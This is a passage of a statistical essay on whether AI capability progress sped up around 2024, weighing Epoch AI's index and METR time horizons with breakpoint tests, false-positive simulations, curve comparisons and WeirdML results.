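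The date is much less certain. Its interval covers 17 months, from three days after GPT-4's release to a few weeks before o1-preview's, so "April 2024" is best read as "some time between spring 2023 and late summer 2024". Both methods also treat each model's score as fixed, so they don't account for errors in the scores, which are largest for the oldest models.

### The same test on METR's data

Epoch AI also applied the method to METR's time horizons and found a breakpoint in October 2024, after which the trend was 40% steeper. That shortens the doubling time by a little under a third. The data came from METR's older set of tasks and went back to GPT-2 in 2019.

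Epoch AI presents the two results as consistent, and both show progress speeding up in 2024. But they differ on the size of the speedup, 40% versus 85%, and their dates are six months apart. Some difference is expected because the METR series has a baseline two years longer, so the slow year after GPT-4 makes up a smaller share of it. The two results are also not fully independent evidence, because the series share many of their recent record-setting models, and an unusually strong run of models in late 2024 and 2025 would steepen both trends.

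### Models released since the analysis

New models allow a more direct test, since neither trend was fitted to them. A single straight line through the 17 data points rises by 10.9 points a year and puts the frontier at about 157 on 9 June 2026, while the two-segment trend puts it at about 163. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 that day, and it scores 162.5 in Epoch AI's September 2026 data. By the middle of September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 166, according to Jaeho Lee and Alexander Barry of Epoch AI. For that date, the straight line gives 160 and the two-segment trend gives 167.

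Refitting the index can shift a score by a point or two, but the two forecasts are six or seven points apart, so the new data clearly fit the steeper slope better. The rate of about 15 points a year is therefore hard to attribute to a lucky run in 2025. However, the slope ratio also depends on how fast the frontier moved before 2024, and the new models provide no information about that.

### Where the baseline starts

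The rate before the break depends heavily on which model comes first. The next table compares end points alone, giving the average rise from each of three possible starting models to GPT-4 Turbo, which came out one day after the estimated breakpoint. The frontier then rose by 16.6 points a year from GPT-4 Turbo to Gemini 3 Pro, and the last column divides that figure by the earlier rate.

| First model | Release | ECI (Epoch AI's error range) | Points a year up to GPT-4 Turbo | Ratio of later rate to earlier |
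|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | December 2021 | 104.0 (82–110) | 9.9 | 1.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 118.6 (104–122) | 4.2 | 4.0 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 (115–133) | 1.4 | 12 |

Moving the start three months later, from Gopher to GPT-3.5, more than halves the earlier rate. The frontier rose by 23 points between Gopher and GPT-4 Turbo, but 15 of those points came in the first 97 days, ending with GPT-3.5's release. Another seven came over the next year, ending with GPT-4's. The remaining 13 months added 1.5 points.

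That last stretch is so flat because GPT-4 was more than five points above the fitted trend, or about eight months ahead at that period's rate of progress. Epoch AI later found that GPT-4 led the index for 352 days. The next-longest lead was o1's, at 98 days, and the models that have led since GPT-4 have typically held first place for about seven weeks. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* points out that this record could mean that GPT-4 was exceptional when it came out or that competition has become much fiercer since.

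A baseline that begins with GPT-4 starts at a peak. The frontier could not rise until another model passed GPT-4, so the measured rate for 2023 is close to zero even if most developers were improving their models quickly. Anthropic's Claude 2, released in July 2023, scored 119 points, and Claude 3 Opus, released less than eight months later, scored almost 127. That is rapid progress by one company, but nearly all of it was below GPT-4's score and so does not appear in the frontier series.

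The date when GPT-4 lost its lead is uncertain. Claude 3 Opus beat it by less than one point, and each model's error range is more than 12 points wide. Epoch AI counts any increase as a new record and concedes that several leads would be somewhat longer if it counted only statistically significant increases.

Starting with Gopher creates the opposite problem, because the first model in any series sets a record automatically. Google's GLaM took the record from Gopher, a DeepMind model, five days later. Gopher's score is also very uncertain, and most of its error range lies below the estimate. The rate up to GPT-4 Turbo would be 7.6 points a year if Gopher's true score were at the top of the range, and 19 if it were at the bottom, which is faster than anything since. Such a large error is unlikely, but a true score below the estimate would shrink the speed-up or remove it.

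These early scores are hard to correct with better testing because the developers of Gopher, GLaM and Megatron-Turing NLG never released the models to the public. Epoch AI normally runs its own tests and collects scores from independent leaderboards to guard against flattering results from developers, but it could not run these three models itself. In its summary of the analysis, Epoch AI advised caution with all estimates from before 2023.

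Epoch AI also states that its conclusions "do not change substantially" without the pre-2023 models. The end points support this for the direction of the change, but not for any particular size of speed-up. Starting with GPT-4 makes progress before the break look slower, so the frontier still speeds up, and by more. The ratios of 4 and 12 both lie outside the published interval of 1.3 to 3.1, which reflects the uncertainty for one baseline, not the effect of choosing another.

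Even the finding that progress sped up depends on choosing a sensible first model. With a strict cut at January 2023, the first frontier model would be Meta's LLaMA-65B, which scored 109 points and came out that February, 18 days before GPT-4. The index rises by 16 points a year from LLaMA-65B to GPT-4 Turbo, about the same as after the break, so the speed-up disappears. LLaMA-65B was not the best model of its day, since GPT-3.5 was almost a year old and scored ten points higher. But the cut excludes GPT-3.5, so LLaMA-65B would count as the frontier under the rule that every new high score does.

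Epoch AI has since changed its baseline. Its April 2026 report went back only to GPT-3.5. Its September 2026 follow-up used the index as published and started from GPT-4, which it judged to be the first true frontier model in that data. The follow-up gives 6 points a year for non-reasoning models and 14 for reasoning models, a ratio a little above 2. Its slower trend is steeper than the 1.4 points a year in the table above because it extends to GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and so includes ten months of faster growth after the April 2024 breakpoint.

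## How often a break is reported where none exists

A least-squares search for a breakpoint always returns a date, even when the true trend is perfectly steady. In that case, it returns the date at which a bent line best fits the random scatter, and the two slopes almost never come out equal. How convincing the April 2024 bend is therefore depends on the method's false-positive rate, which is how often it reports a break in data that contain none. Ho and colleagues measured this rate for their own method by simulation, and it averaged 38%. Epoch AI later judged the bend by a different criterion, under which a standard correction for having searched for the date raises the p-value from about 0.01 to about 0.05.

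### A simulation with a known answer

Ho and colleagues generated artificial AI models and artificial benchmarks, so they knew the true capability of every model. In their example, 600 models appear at random dates between 2020 and 2030. Capability rises along a straight line at a rate based on the real frontier's 0.55 units a year, where one unit is about 24 points on the ECI. Each model differs from the line by a random amount, typically 0.05 units. In some runs the line steepens at a chosen date, such as the start of 2027, and in others it stays straight. Thirty benchmarks get harder at a steady rate.

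The researchers then set aside the true capabilities and used only the data an analyst would have. They gave each model scores on a random quarter of the benchmarks and dropped scores near 0% or 100%. From the remaining scores, they re-estimated each model's capability, selected the frontier models and fitted a trend with one bend, estimating the bend's date as part of the fit. They counted a speed-up as detected if the later slope was more than twice the earlier one.

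With moderate noise, the method detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months when all models sped up. Noise affected detection time most. Raising it from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Detection was 27% quicker when every model sped up than when only a quarter did.

The method took about as long to detect an eightfold speed-up as a doubling, even though the larger change should stand out from the noise much sooner. One possible reason is that the rule is so easy to trigger that it often goes off by chance soon after a real break.

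The method reported a speed-up in 38% of the runs that had none, on average. The rate ranged from 14% to 54%, depending on the noise and the length of the observation window.

Fast detection and frequent false positives probably have the same cause. Three months after the pace doubles, models are only about 0.14 units above the old trend, or roughly three ECI points. A slope fitted to such a short period is very imprecise, but the rule depends only on the ratio of the slopes, so a ratio of 2 counts the same whether the later segment covers three months or three years.

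A detection is therefore weak evidence by itself. Even if the method caught every real speed-up, a false-positive rate of 0.38 means a detection would multiply the odds of one by at most 1/0.38, or 2.6. That would raise the probability of a speed-up from 50% to 72%. It would rise to 88% with the lowest false-positive rate in the simulation and 65% with the highest.

Ho and colleagues advise using the method together with other evidence to flag possible accelerations for further study. They call it "ad hoc" and suggest borrowing from sequential testing, a branch of statistics for testing data repeatedly as they arrive. But in their summary for general readers, they wrote that they could "reliably" detect a twofold speed-up within two to three months, and they left out the false-positive rate.

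The simulated data are also tidier than real data. Every artificial model scores close to the trend, so many have a chance of setting a record, whereas real models vary far more. Google DeepMind's small Gemma 2B, for example, came out eight days before Claude 3 Opus and scored 37 ECI points lower. In Epoch AI's series, eleven models set records in the 19 months after the breakpoint, an average of fewer than two every three months. Two points seem too few for anyone to have detected a new slope.

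The simulation also draws its noise from a normal distribution, in which large outliers are rare. When Ho and colleagues checked this assumption against real data, three of four statistical tests rejected it. The 38% therefore shows that this kind of method can often report a break where none exists, but the rate for real data could be higher or lower.

### The same method on real scores

When Ho and colleagues applied the method to real models released since 2023, it put a breakpoint in April 2024. The frontier rose by 0.352 units a year before that date and 0.689 units a year afterwards. The ratio of 1.95 is just under the threshold of 2, so by their own rule they did not detect an acceleration. When they added about 100 older benchmark scores, the ratio fell to around 1.7 and the breakpoint moved to mid-2024.

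The two slopes are about 8.4 and 16.4 ECI points a year, close to the 8.3 and 15.5 in Epoch AI's December analysis. That agreement adds little evidence, because both analyses used Epoch AI's benchmark collection and nearly the same fit.

Missing the threshold by 0.05 also means little, because the threshold is a round number and correcting the date of one model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, moves the ratio in Epoch AI's series from 1.85 to about 2.0. The simulation is more informative. If 38% of the runs without a speed-up had a ratio above 2, at least 38% had a ratio above 1.95, so the real ratio would not be unusual without a speed-up.

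The comparison probably overstates the risk of a false positive, because the real series has more than a year of data on each side of the break, and a long window should produce fewer false positives than a short one. But the slope ratio doesn't show how many fewer. A better test measures how much adding the break improves the fit, as Epoch AI's comparison of AIC values does.

### Testing a date found by searching

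The classic test for a break is named after the economist Gregory Chow, who introduced it in Chow (1960), *Tests of Equality Between Sets of Coefficients in Two Linear Regressions*. The analyst names a date in advance, fits a single trend to all the data, and then fits a second version in which the trend may differ before and after that date. If the second version reduces the squared error by more than chance would explain, the test reports a break. In the notation of Hansen (2012), whose lecture *Structural Breaks* covers the test and its successors, the statistic is essentially

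F = ((E₁ − E₂) / k) / (E₂ / (n − m))

E₁ is the squared error of the single trend, E₂ is the squared error of the broken trend, k is the number of coefficients that may change, n is the number of data points, and m is the number of coefficients in the broken trend.

For Epoch AI's 17 models, the average squared error is 13.9 without a break and 8.1 with one. Only the slope may change, so k is 1, and the broken trend has three coefficients (a level and two slopes), so m is 3. This gives an F of about 10. If there were no break, a value at least that large would occur about 0.7% of the time.

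That figure would be right if someone had chosen 8 April 2024 before looking at the scores. Epoch AI instead tried 5,000 dates and kept the best one. With enough dates to choose from, random scatter will often make one look significant.

AIC partly allows for this by counting the date as an extra parameter. Adding the bend lowers AIC by 5.2 even after a penalty of 4 for the two extra parameters, so it improves the error term by 9.2. This improvement is a likelihood-ratio statistic. With two ordinary extra parameters, chance alone would produce a value of 9.2 or more about 1% of the time, which gives the p-value of 0.01.

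If the trend has no bend, however, the two slopes are equal and every candidate break date gives the same straight line, so there is no true date to estimate. Piepho and Ogutu (2003), in *Inference for the break point in segmented regression*, explain that standard likelihood theory fails for this reason. Andrews (1993), in *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point*, makes the same point about a much wider class of models.

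Andrews's solution uses the largest test statistic over all the candidate dates. He worked out how large that maximum tends to be when there is no break, and the analyst compares the observed maximum with his values instead of the ordinary critical values. His values depend on how many coefficients may change and on how much of the data the search leaves out at each end. Andrews (2003) published a correction with a more accurate table based on 100,000 simulated repetitions.

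The manual page *Testing for a change in the slope* in R Documentation describes another method, devised by the statistician Robert Davies. The analyst runs an ordinary test at several evenly spaced dates, takes the smallest p-value and raises it to allow for the choice. The increase is larger when the test statistic changes more from date to date, because each date is then almost a new chance of a false positive. Testing two neighbouring dates that give nearly the same result hardly raises that risk. The corrected p-value is an upper bound on the true one, so the method is slightly conservative. Davies's version for linear models also works in small samples.

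### The April 2024 break after correction

Epoch AI excluded the first and last tenth of the dates from its search for a break and let only the slope change. For that case, Andrews gives critical values of 7.58 at the 10% level, 9.11 at the 5% level and 12.59 at the 1% level. Epoch AI's test statistic of 9.2 is barely above the 5% value, so the p-value is just under 0.05, about five times what it would be if the search were ignored. The bend removed 42% of the straight line's squared error and would have needed to remove 52% to reach the 1% level.

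The next table compares the possible treatments. All the p-values follow from Epoch AI's published fit, and the last one also uses the models' release dates.

| Treatment of the break date | p-value |
|---|---|
| Fixed in advance, large-sample formula | 0.002 |
| Fixed in advance, F test for 17 points | 0.007 |
| Counted as an ordinary parameter | 0.010 |
| Found by searching, Andrews's table | just under 0.05 |
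| Found by searching, small-sample bound of Davies's type | about 0.04 |

Andrews's table is only an approximation here. Its values are for large samples and, as Hansen points out, for explanatory variables whose behaviour stays the same over time, but the explanatory variable in a trend is the date, which keeps rising. The values also don't reflect the requirement that Epoch AI's two segments meet. That requirement makes the results at neighbouring dates more alike, so Andrews's values are probably a little too strict in that respect.

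The bound in the last row, about 0.04, allows for the small sample, the actual release dates and the requirement that the segments meet. It is about six times the 0.007 for a date fixed in advance, so searching 5,000 dates raised the risk of a false positive about as much as running six separate tests would have.

Small samples can distort these tests badly. Hansen applied the Andrews test to a model of American economic growth with seven coefficients and about 50 years of quarterly data. Large-sample theory gave a p-value of 0.008. When Hansen instead simulated data without a break, using the same explanatory variables, the p-value rose to 0.106. Epoch AI's model is much simpler, but it has only 17 data points.

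A p-value near 0.05 is not evidence against a speed-up either, because a test with so few points will miss many real changes. According to the documentation for the statistics program Stata, tests based on the largest statistic also have much less power than tests that average over all the dates.

Climate researchers face a similar problem with much longer records. In *A recent surge in global warming is not detectable yet*, Beaulieu, Gallagher and colleagues (2024) looked for a recent increase in the rate of warming in four global temperature records covering 1850 to 2023, and concluded that none was detectable yet. Warming may still have sped up, but by too little, or for too short a time, to stand out from natural variation.

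### Why the 17 points are not independent

The p-values in the table and Epoch AI's resampling checks, which draw models one at a time, assume that each model's deviation from the trend is independent of the others. Cross-validation, which judges a curve by how well it predicts data left out of the fit, can also mislead when those data are closely related to the data used in the fit.

A model joins a frontier series only by setting a record, so the series never falls and its points depend on one another. If GPT-4's score was too high by luck, for example, later models had to beat that inflated score to be included. Seventeen points chosen this way hold less information than 17 independent measurements.

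The models are also related. OpenAI made ten of the 17, including closely related models such as o3 and o3-pro, released eight weeks apart, and GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro, released two months apart. If a developer finds a better training method, several consecutive models will be above the trend. The scores are also linked because the index estimates them all from the same set of benchmarks. An error in the estimated difficulty of one hard benchmark will shift the score of every model tested on it.

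Because this kind of persistence affects tests for breaks, Vogelsang (1997), in *Wald-Type Tests for Detecting Breaks in the Trend Function*, had to derive separate results for deviations that fade quickly and for deviations that accumulate like a random walk. A random walk can drift upwards for a long time without any change in the underlying trend, and on a chart the drift looks like a new slope.

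In Epoch AI's series, the correlation between one model's distance from the bent trend and the next model's is about 0.23. With a correlation of that size, 17 evenly spaced points would give about as much information about the slope as 11 independent ones. The test statistic would fall from 9.2 to about 5.8, well below the 10% critical value. But the estimate of 0.23 is very uncertain. Its standard error is about 0.24, and it depends on one pair of neighbours, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are both far above the trend. The data are therefore compatible both with no correlation and with enough to make the bend statistically insignificant.

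The scatter is also uneven, with a typical distance from the trend of about 4.3 points for the six models before the break and 1.6 points for the eleven after it. O'Reilly and Whelan (2005), in *Testing Parameter Stability*, found that Andrews's critical values perform poorly when the amount of scatter changes and when the explanatory variables are highly persistent. They recommend simulating new critical values in a way that preserves the uneven scatter. Nobody appears to have done this for the ECI series, so 0.04 or 0.05 is best read as the p-value under favourable assumptions.

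### Two measures, one run of releases

Both groups cite METR's time horizons in support of the April 2024 break. Epoch AI found a bend in METR's data in October 2024. Ho and colleagues compared METR's long-run doubling time of seven months with its more recent four months and got a ratio of 1.75, not far from their own 1.95. METR's measure and the one that showed the April 2024 break follow the same industry over the same months, so their chances of showing a false break cannot be multiplied as if they were independent. If they were independent and each had a one-in-twenty chance, both would show a false break in only one of 400 cases.

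In the version of METR's data that Epoch AI used, 15 models set records. Four of them, GPT-4, o1, o3 and GPT-5, also set records on the ECI, and o1-preview set METR's record on the same day that its sister model o1-mini set the ECI's. These models are at important points in both series, since GPT-4 came out about a year before the April 2024 break and the others all came out after it.

Even where different models hold the record in the two series, their release dates and the causes of their gains overlap. Both series were held back in 2023 because few developers had a model that rivaled GPT-4. Both were lifted in late 2024 and 2025, when several developers adopted reinforcement learning within months of each other. If the timing of those releases was partly luck, it affected both trends.

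The second measure does guard against measurement error. METR's tasks and the benchmarks in the ECI have different flaws, so it is unlikely that faulty tests alone made the models of 2025 look strong on both. Like two stopwatches at one race, the measures can confirm the runner's time but cannot show whether the runner would be as fast in another race.

The frontier models of 2026 provide a more independent test, because they were not used to choose April 2024 as the breakpoint. They are close to the steeper trend, and the search for a break date does not weaken this evidence that the faster rate lasted.

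## Eight curves compared on four measures

Epoch AI's December analysis compared only a straight line and a line with one bend, and judged both on the scores used to fit them. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* fitted eight curves to four measures of capability and ranked them by how well they predicted later models. On three of the measures, curves that speed up predicted better than a constant pace did. The best predictor across those three was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all other models. On the fourth measure, a single straight line predicted best.

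Ranking curves by predictive accuracy accounts for extra parameters more directly than AIC and BIC do. A curve with extra parameters can fit the random scatter in past data, but it will then usually predict badly.

### The four measures

Epoch AI used the ECI and the natural logarithm of the horizons from METR's Time Horizon 1.1. It extended the ECI back to March 2022 using its earlier score for GPT-3.5.

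Epoch AI also built a mathematics index from models' answers to individual questions. The questions come from the hardest level of the MATH benchmark, the OTIS Mock AIME papers, all four tiers of FrontierMath, and MathArena, which tests models on recent contests. It used the same formula as for the ECI, but estimated a difficulty and a slope for each question instead of each benchmark.

If every weak model fails a question and every strong one solves it, the best-fitting slope is infinite. Epoch AI prevented this by penalizing extreme values, and tuned the penalty so that 95% of the questions had a slope within a factor of ten of the median. It then rescaled the abilities using the same two reference models as the ECI.

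The mathematics index has little room to show further progress. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on FrontierMath's hardest tier and Claude Fable 5 scored 88%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% for that model. The index could rank the models of early 2026 but would need harder questions to track the pace of progress since then.

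Epoch AI made a similar index from WeirdML V2, a set of 17 machine-learning tasks with unusual data. In one task, a model has to write a program that learns to recognise a shape from 512 points in a plane, some of which are noise. Other tasks include reassembling shuffled images, predicting the winner of a chess game between beginners from its moves, and classifying handwritten digits with only 26 labelled examples. WeirdML gives each model five submissions per attempt and counts the best one. After each submission, the model sees the program's output and its accuracy on the test data. The code has two minutes to run on a single graphics chip.

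Guessing can score well on some of these tasks. Always predicting a win for White, for example, gets about half of the chess games right. Other tasks have a ceiling well below 100%. Epoch AI therefore rescaled each accuracy before fitting the index, so that the guessing rate became 0% and the ceiling became 100%. With a guessing rate of 50% and a ceiling of 80%, an accuracy of 65% would count as 50%.

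### The eight curves

In the formulas below, y is the score and t is the number of years since the first model in the series. The other letters are constants that Epoch AI estimated by least squares.

| Curve | Formula | What it implies for the future |
|---|---|---|
| **Constant pace** | | |
| One line | y = a + bt | The pace never changes |
| **Sudden change** | | |
| Separate lines | y = a₁ + b₁t for non-reasoning models, y = a₂ + b₂t for reasoning models | Reasoning models keep a constant pace of their own |
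| Breakpoint | y = a + bt + c × max(t − T, 0) | The pace stays constant after date T |
| **Gradual acceleration** | | |
| Log-augmented | y = a + t(b + c ln t) | The pace rises, but by less each year |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | The pace rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p | The pace keeps rising, more steeply for a larger p |
| Exponential | y = a + be^(ct) | The pace grows by the same percentage each year |
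| Hyperbolic | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) | The score becomes infinite at date t₀ |

The separate lines do not have to meet, so they can represent a one-off jump as well as a new slope. They divide the data by type of model rather than by date, because developers kept releasing strong non-reasoning models for some months after o1-preview. The breakpoint curve has to be continuous, and it becomes a single line when BIC does not favour a bend.

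On METR's scale, these differences are larger than they look, because y is already the logarithm of the time horizon. An exponential in y means the doubling time shrinks by the same percentage each year, and a hyperbola means the time horizon becomes infinite on a definite date.

Epoch AI allowed the gradual curves only to steepen, so only the separate lines or the breakpoint curve could show a slowdown.

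### Predicting later models

For each measure, Epoch AI fitted every curve to the early data and compared its predictions with the later scores. It then added one observation to the early data and fitted the curves again, repeating this through the series. This procedure, called expanding-window cross-validation, resembles forecasting with data from past models only. The shortest windows end in January 2024 for METR's time horizon, June 2024 for the ECI, September 2024 for mathematics and January 2025 for WeirdML.

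Epoch AI measured forecast error as the root mean square error (the square root of the average squared miss), which gives large misses more weight. It calculated this for the next observation alone and for all observations within three, six, nine and twelve months. It chose six months as the main test in advance, because a shorter period hardly tests a forecast and a longer one leaves too few windows.

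Three windows on the ECI illustrate the comparison. The errors below are in index points and come from refitting three of the curves to the frontier models in Epoch AI's September 2026 data, plus GPT-3.5. Each row covers the models that set records in the following six months.

| Last model in the fit | One line | Separate lines | Quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 (December 2024) | 8.1 | 4.8 | 1.1 |
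| o3 (April 2025) | 5.0 | 2.4 | 4.3 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 4.4 | 1.4 | 4.8 |
| Average | 5.9 | 2.9 | 3.4 |

The single line was too low for every model it predicted. In December 2024, the reasoning line was based on only two models, o1-mini and o1. It rose by 23 points a year and overshot badly, while the quadratic was off by about one point. By August 2025, the reasoning line was based on six models and rose by 14 points a year, and it predicted the next four records well. The quadratic now overshot, predicting 162 for GPT-5.3 Codex, which scored 156.

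On average, the separate lines did best and the quadratic came close, as Epoch AI also found. But without the window that ends with GPT-5, the quadratic would have had the lower average. The single line has the worst average either way, so the evidence against a constant pace is much stronger than the evidence for any particular kind of speed-up.

The windows also share most of their data. Because the fit grows by one model at a time, Gemini 3 Pro falls within the six-month forecasts of three successive windows, and a lucky or unlucky score for that model affects all three. Only three non-overlapping six-month periods fit between June 2024 and the report's publication in April 2026. On the ECI, no window before December 2024 could contain a reasoning trend, because fitting a trend line requires at least two reasoning models.

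### Four versions of the data

Epoch AI repeated the comparison on the four versions of each series that it used to test for changes in release habits: record-setting models only, the main numbered releases of three developers, the best score on each day, and daily values interpolated between records.

The version that uses the best score on each day can show a speed-up even when capability rises at a constant rate. Suppose capability rises by ten points a year and developers release one model a year. The best available score then lags behind what developers can achieve by five points on average. If they switch to monthly releases, the average lag falls to less than half a point, so the series gains more than four points from the change of schedule alone.

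Interpolation removes most of this effect. Between o1-mini, at 136.6 points, and o1, at 142.7, the interpolated series rises evenly for 96 days instead of staying flat and then jumping. Each calendar day also counts once, however many models came out around it. Interpolation has a drawback for a forecasting test, because the value for a day between two releases depends on the later release, which no forecaster could have known about at the time.

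For the two versions made up of individual models, Epoch AI also calculated the errors in two ways. One weights every release equally, and the other weights every day equally so that a few weeks with many releases cannot dominate the result. Its broad conclusions held throughout.

### The results on three measures

Epoch AI found strong evidence that progress had sped up on the ECI, METR's time horizon and the mathematics index, compared with a single straight line from 2023 onward. When reasoning and non-reasoning models were given separate lines, the reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. On METR's logarithmic scale, a slope two to three times as steep means the doubling time is a third to a half as long.

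In the later ECI data, Epoch AI's line for reasoning models stood at 137.3 points on 12 September 2024, when o1-mini came out, and its line for other models stood at 132.6. The gap of 4.7 points, a rough estimate of the jump's size, equals about nine months of progress at the slower rate. The line for reasoning models also rose faster, so the gap had grown to more than eight points by the end of February 2025. These figures don't show whether reasoning training caused the difference, because the split also depends on how an analyst classifies the models.

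Several of the accelerating curves predicted nearly equally well on each measure, so Epoch AI concluded that it could not determine a precise growth rate. To find the curves close to the best, it ran trials that each left out one model or, in the daily versions, a continuous tenth of the data. A curve joined the "best-performing" group if it beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these trials. In a series of 20 or fewer models, one trial is at least 5% of the total, so a curve could join by beating the winner once.

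Epoch AI calls this an approximate technique, not a formal statistical test. The trials show whether the ranking depends on one model, but not how likely a steady trend would be to produce the same ranking by chance. Estimating that would require simulating many series without a speed-up and running the whole comparison on each, as Ho and colleagues did for their simpler method.

The mathematics index adds little independent confirmation, because the ECI already includes results from FrontierMath and the mock AIME, two of the index's main sources. All three measures also draw heavily on programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and developers can easily use reinforcement learning. Epoch AI warns that the speed-up may be less general than it appears from the headline numbers.

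The curves that were close in April have since diverged. Fitted to the 17 ECI records from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.4 Pro (March 2026), a single line gives about 162 points for 9 November, the reasoning line gives 167, and a quadratic gives 174. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released that day, scored 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). Epoch AI's reasoning line, fitted to data up to June, gives about 168 for that date, with a 90% range from 164 to 174.

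This result favours a pace that is still rising, but Bogaart and colleagues point out that it comes from only one model. The previous record, GPT-6 Astra's 169, is between the reasoning line's 165 and the quadratic's value of about 170 for mid-September. Epoch AI had also just changed how it calculates the index, which moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by about one point on average.

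### Why WeirdML shows no speed-up

A single line predicted best on WeirdML V2. The benchmark consists of programming tasks marked by a computer, so a speed-up would be likely there according to Epoch AI's reasoning about reinforcement learning. Epoch AI offers two explanations. The first is that models get only five attempts and no outside tools, a setting that recent training has not focused on. The second is that the data include only about a year of models from before reasoning models arrived.

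A later experiment, WeirdML's *Agentic WeirdML*, gave two models released in April 2026 the tools that the standard test lacks. The models worked as coding agents on the same 17 tasks. They could explore the training data, run experiments on a graphics chip and test their programs before submitting anything, but they still had only five scored submissions. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 87.9%, up from 76.4% in the standard test, while GPT-5.5 improved only from 84.9% to 88.3%. The best scores that any model had achieved on each task average 92.3%, so the agent setup closed nearly three-quarters of the gap to that average for Claude Opus 4.7 and almost half of it for GPT-5.5.

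Most of the gain came from consistency, as the agents seldom beat the best earlier score on a task but came close to it much more often. On a few tasks, they also trained a model in advance and pasted the result into their submission to avoid the two-minute training limit. These scores stayed in WeirdML because the rules allowed this and its effect was unclear.

The standard setup therefore holds models back. It could hide a speed-up only if it held the newest models back more than older ones, because an equal handicap for every model would leave the slope unchanged. Testing that would require agent runs with models such as GPT-4 and o1, but the experiment included only two models, both from the same month. Those two gained very different amounts, so the handicap varies even among models of the same age.

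The shortage of early data is easier to check. WeirdML has no models from before mid-2023, because most of them could not take in enough text at once to attempt the tasks. In *WeirdML Time Horizons*, the benchmark's creator converted the scores of ten successive record holders into time horizons and fitted a single exponential. The horizon doubled every 4.8 months, with an interval of 3.8 to 5.8, and showed no visible bend in 2024. Only three of the ten came out before o1-preview:

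| Model | Release | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | June 2023 | 24 minutes | 4 to 51 minutes |
| Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | 1.1 hours | 16 minutes to 2.3 hours |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 1.9 hours | 59 minutes to 3.5 hours |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 6.2 hours | 4.2 to 10.5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 37.7 hours | 21.6 to 62.4 hours |

The horizon doubled about every five months from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It then more than tripled in the three months between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview, and doubled about every six and a half months from o1-preview to Claude Opus 4.6. These estimates look like a jump, after which growth was no faster than before. A single line through all ten models would spread the jump over the whole period.

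The doubling rate before o1-preview is too uncertain to support much of a conclusion. The horizon would have doubled every two and a half months if GPT-4's true horizon were at the bottom of its interval, and every ten months if it were at the top. Because of the uncertainty about GPT-4 alone, the pace since then could be anywhere from less than half as fast as before to about 60% faster.

The horizons are based on language models' guesses about how long a human researcher would need, because nobody has timed people on these tasks. For three of the tasks, the creator's guesses were between a third and an eighth of the models' guesses. Correcting for this difference lengthened the doubling time only to 5.7 months, so the trend is less sensitive to errors in the guesses than the individual horizons are.

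The prediction test has even less data. Its shortest WeirdML window ends in January 2025, which leaves 15 months of later data, enough for two six-month periods that don't overlap. Among the ten record holders, o1-preview is the only reasoning model from before April 2025, so a separate line for reasoning models would have started with one point, which is too few to give a slope. With so few models, the test would probably favour a single line even if WeirdML scores had started rising moderately faster.

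## Whether reasoning models account for the faster trend

The separate lines that Epoch AI fitted to reasoning and non-reasoning models predict later scores well, but they don't show that reasoning training caused the faster pace. The trend seems to have sped up before the public had any reasoning models. Epoch AI's first breakpoint, 8 April 2024, came five months before the release of o1-preview, and even its 90% interval ended a few weeks before that release.

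### A bend before the first reasoning model

An independent analyst found a break at a similar date in METR's time horizons. The analyst fitted a straight line and a line with one bend to the logarithm of the horizons of record-setting models, and the bent line had the lower BIC. The analyst then refitted both lines a few thousand times, each time leaving out a random fifth of the models, and the bent line usually still had the lower BIC.

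A reader experienced with such regressions doubted the date of the bend and predicted that it would vary by several months between trials. The analyst then published the distribution of dates. The median was about 22 April 2024, and half of the dates fell between 20 February and 7 May of that year. The 5th percentile was the start of 2023, and the 95th was 11 May 2024. The bend can therefore fall more than a year earlier than the median, but it rarely falls more than three weeks later, and almost never as late as September 2024.

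Other fits to METR's data give different dates for the bend. Epoch AI put it in October 2024, a month after o1-preview. Korenblit, a data science undergraduate who also allowed for errors in the human task times, put it in early 2024, with a trend more than seven times as steep afterwards. A ratio that large suggests that the flat period after GPT-4 largely determines the slope before the bend. In a comparison that weights each curve by how well it predicts left-out data, Korenblit's bent line got 64% of the weight and the straight line got the rest. The two fitted almost equally well, and Korenblit called the result "a lean, not a clear win".

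Another reader of the first analysis objected to BIC itself because its penalty for extra parameters doesn't reflect how plausible a bend was beforehand. The reader proposed choosing starting odds, such as 4 to 1 in favor of a straight line, and multiplying them by the Bayes factor, which measures the strength of the evidence. Epoch AI calculated a Bayes factor of 5.7 in favor of a bend for the ECI. With the 4 to 1 starting odds, that gives a 59% probability of a bend, and with even odds it gives 85%.

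Part of the puzzle comes from the fitted curve, which cannot jump because its two segments must meet. If capability jumped in September 2024 and then grew faster, the best-fitting curve would bend upward before then to reach the higher level in time.

The separate lines in Epoch AI's later analysis show how large this effect could be. When o1-mini came out, the reasoning line was 4.7 points above the non-reasoning line and rising about 7.8 points a year faster. Extended backwards, the two lines meet about seven months earlier, in early February 2024. A method that cannot represent jumps would tend to report a bend near that date, even if nothing changed until September.

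The errors of the bent trend fit this explanation. Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, released between February and May 2024, are about two points or more below it, and o1, released in December, is about two points above. A bend in spring 2024 is therefore weak evidence against reasoning models as the cause. The scores of the other models are stronger evidence.

### Fourteen points a year against six

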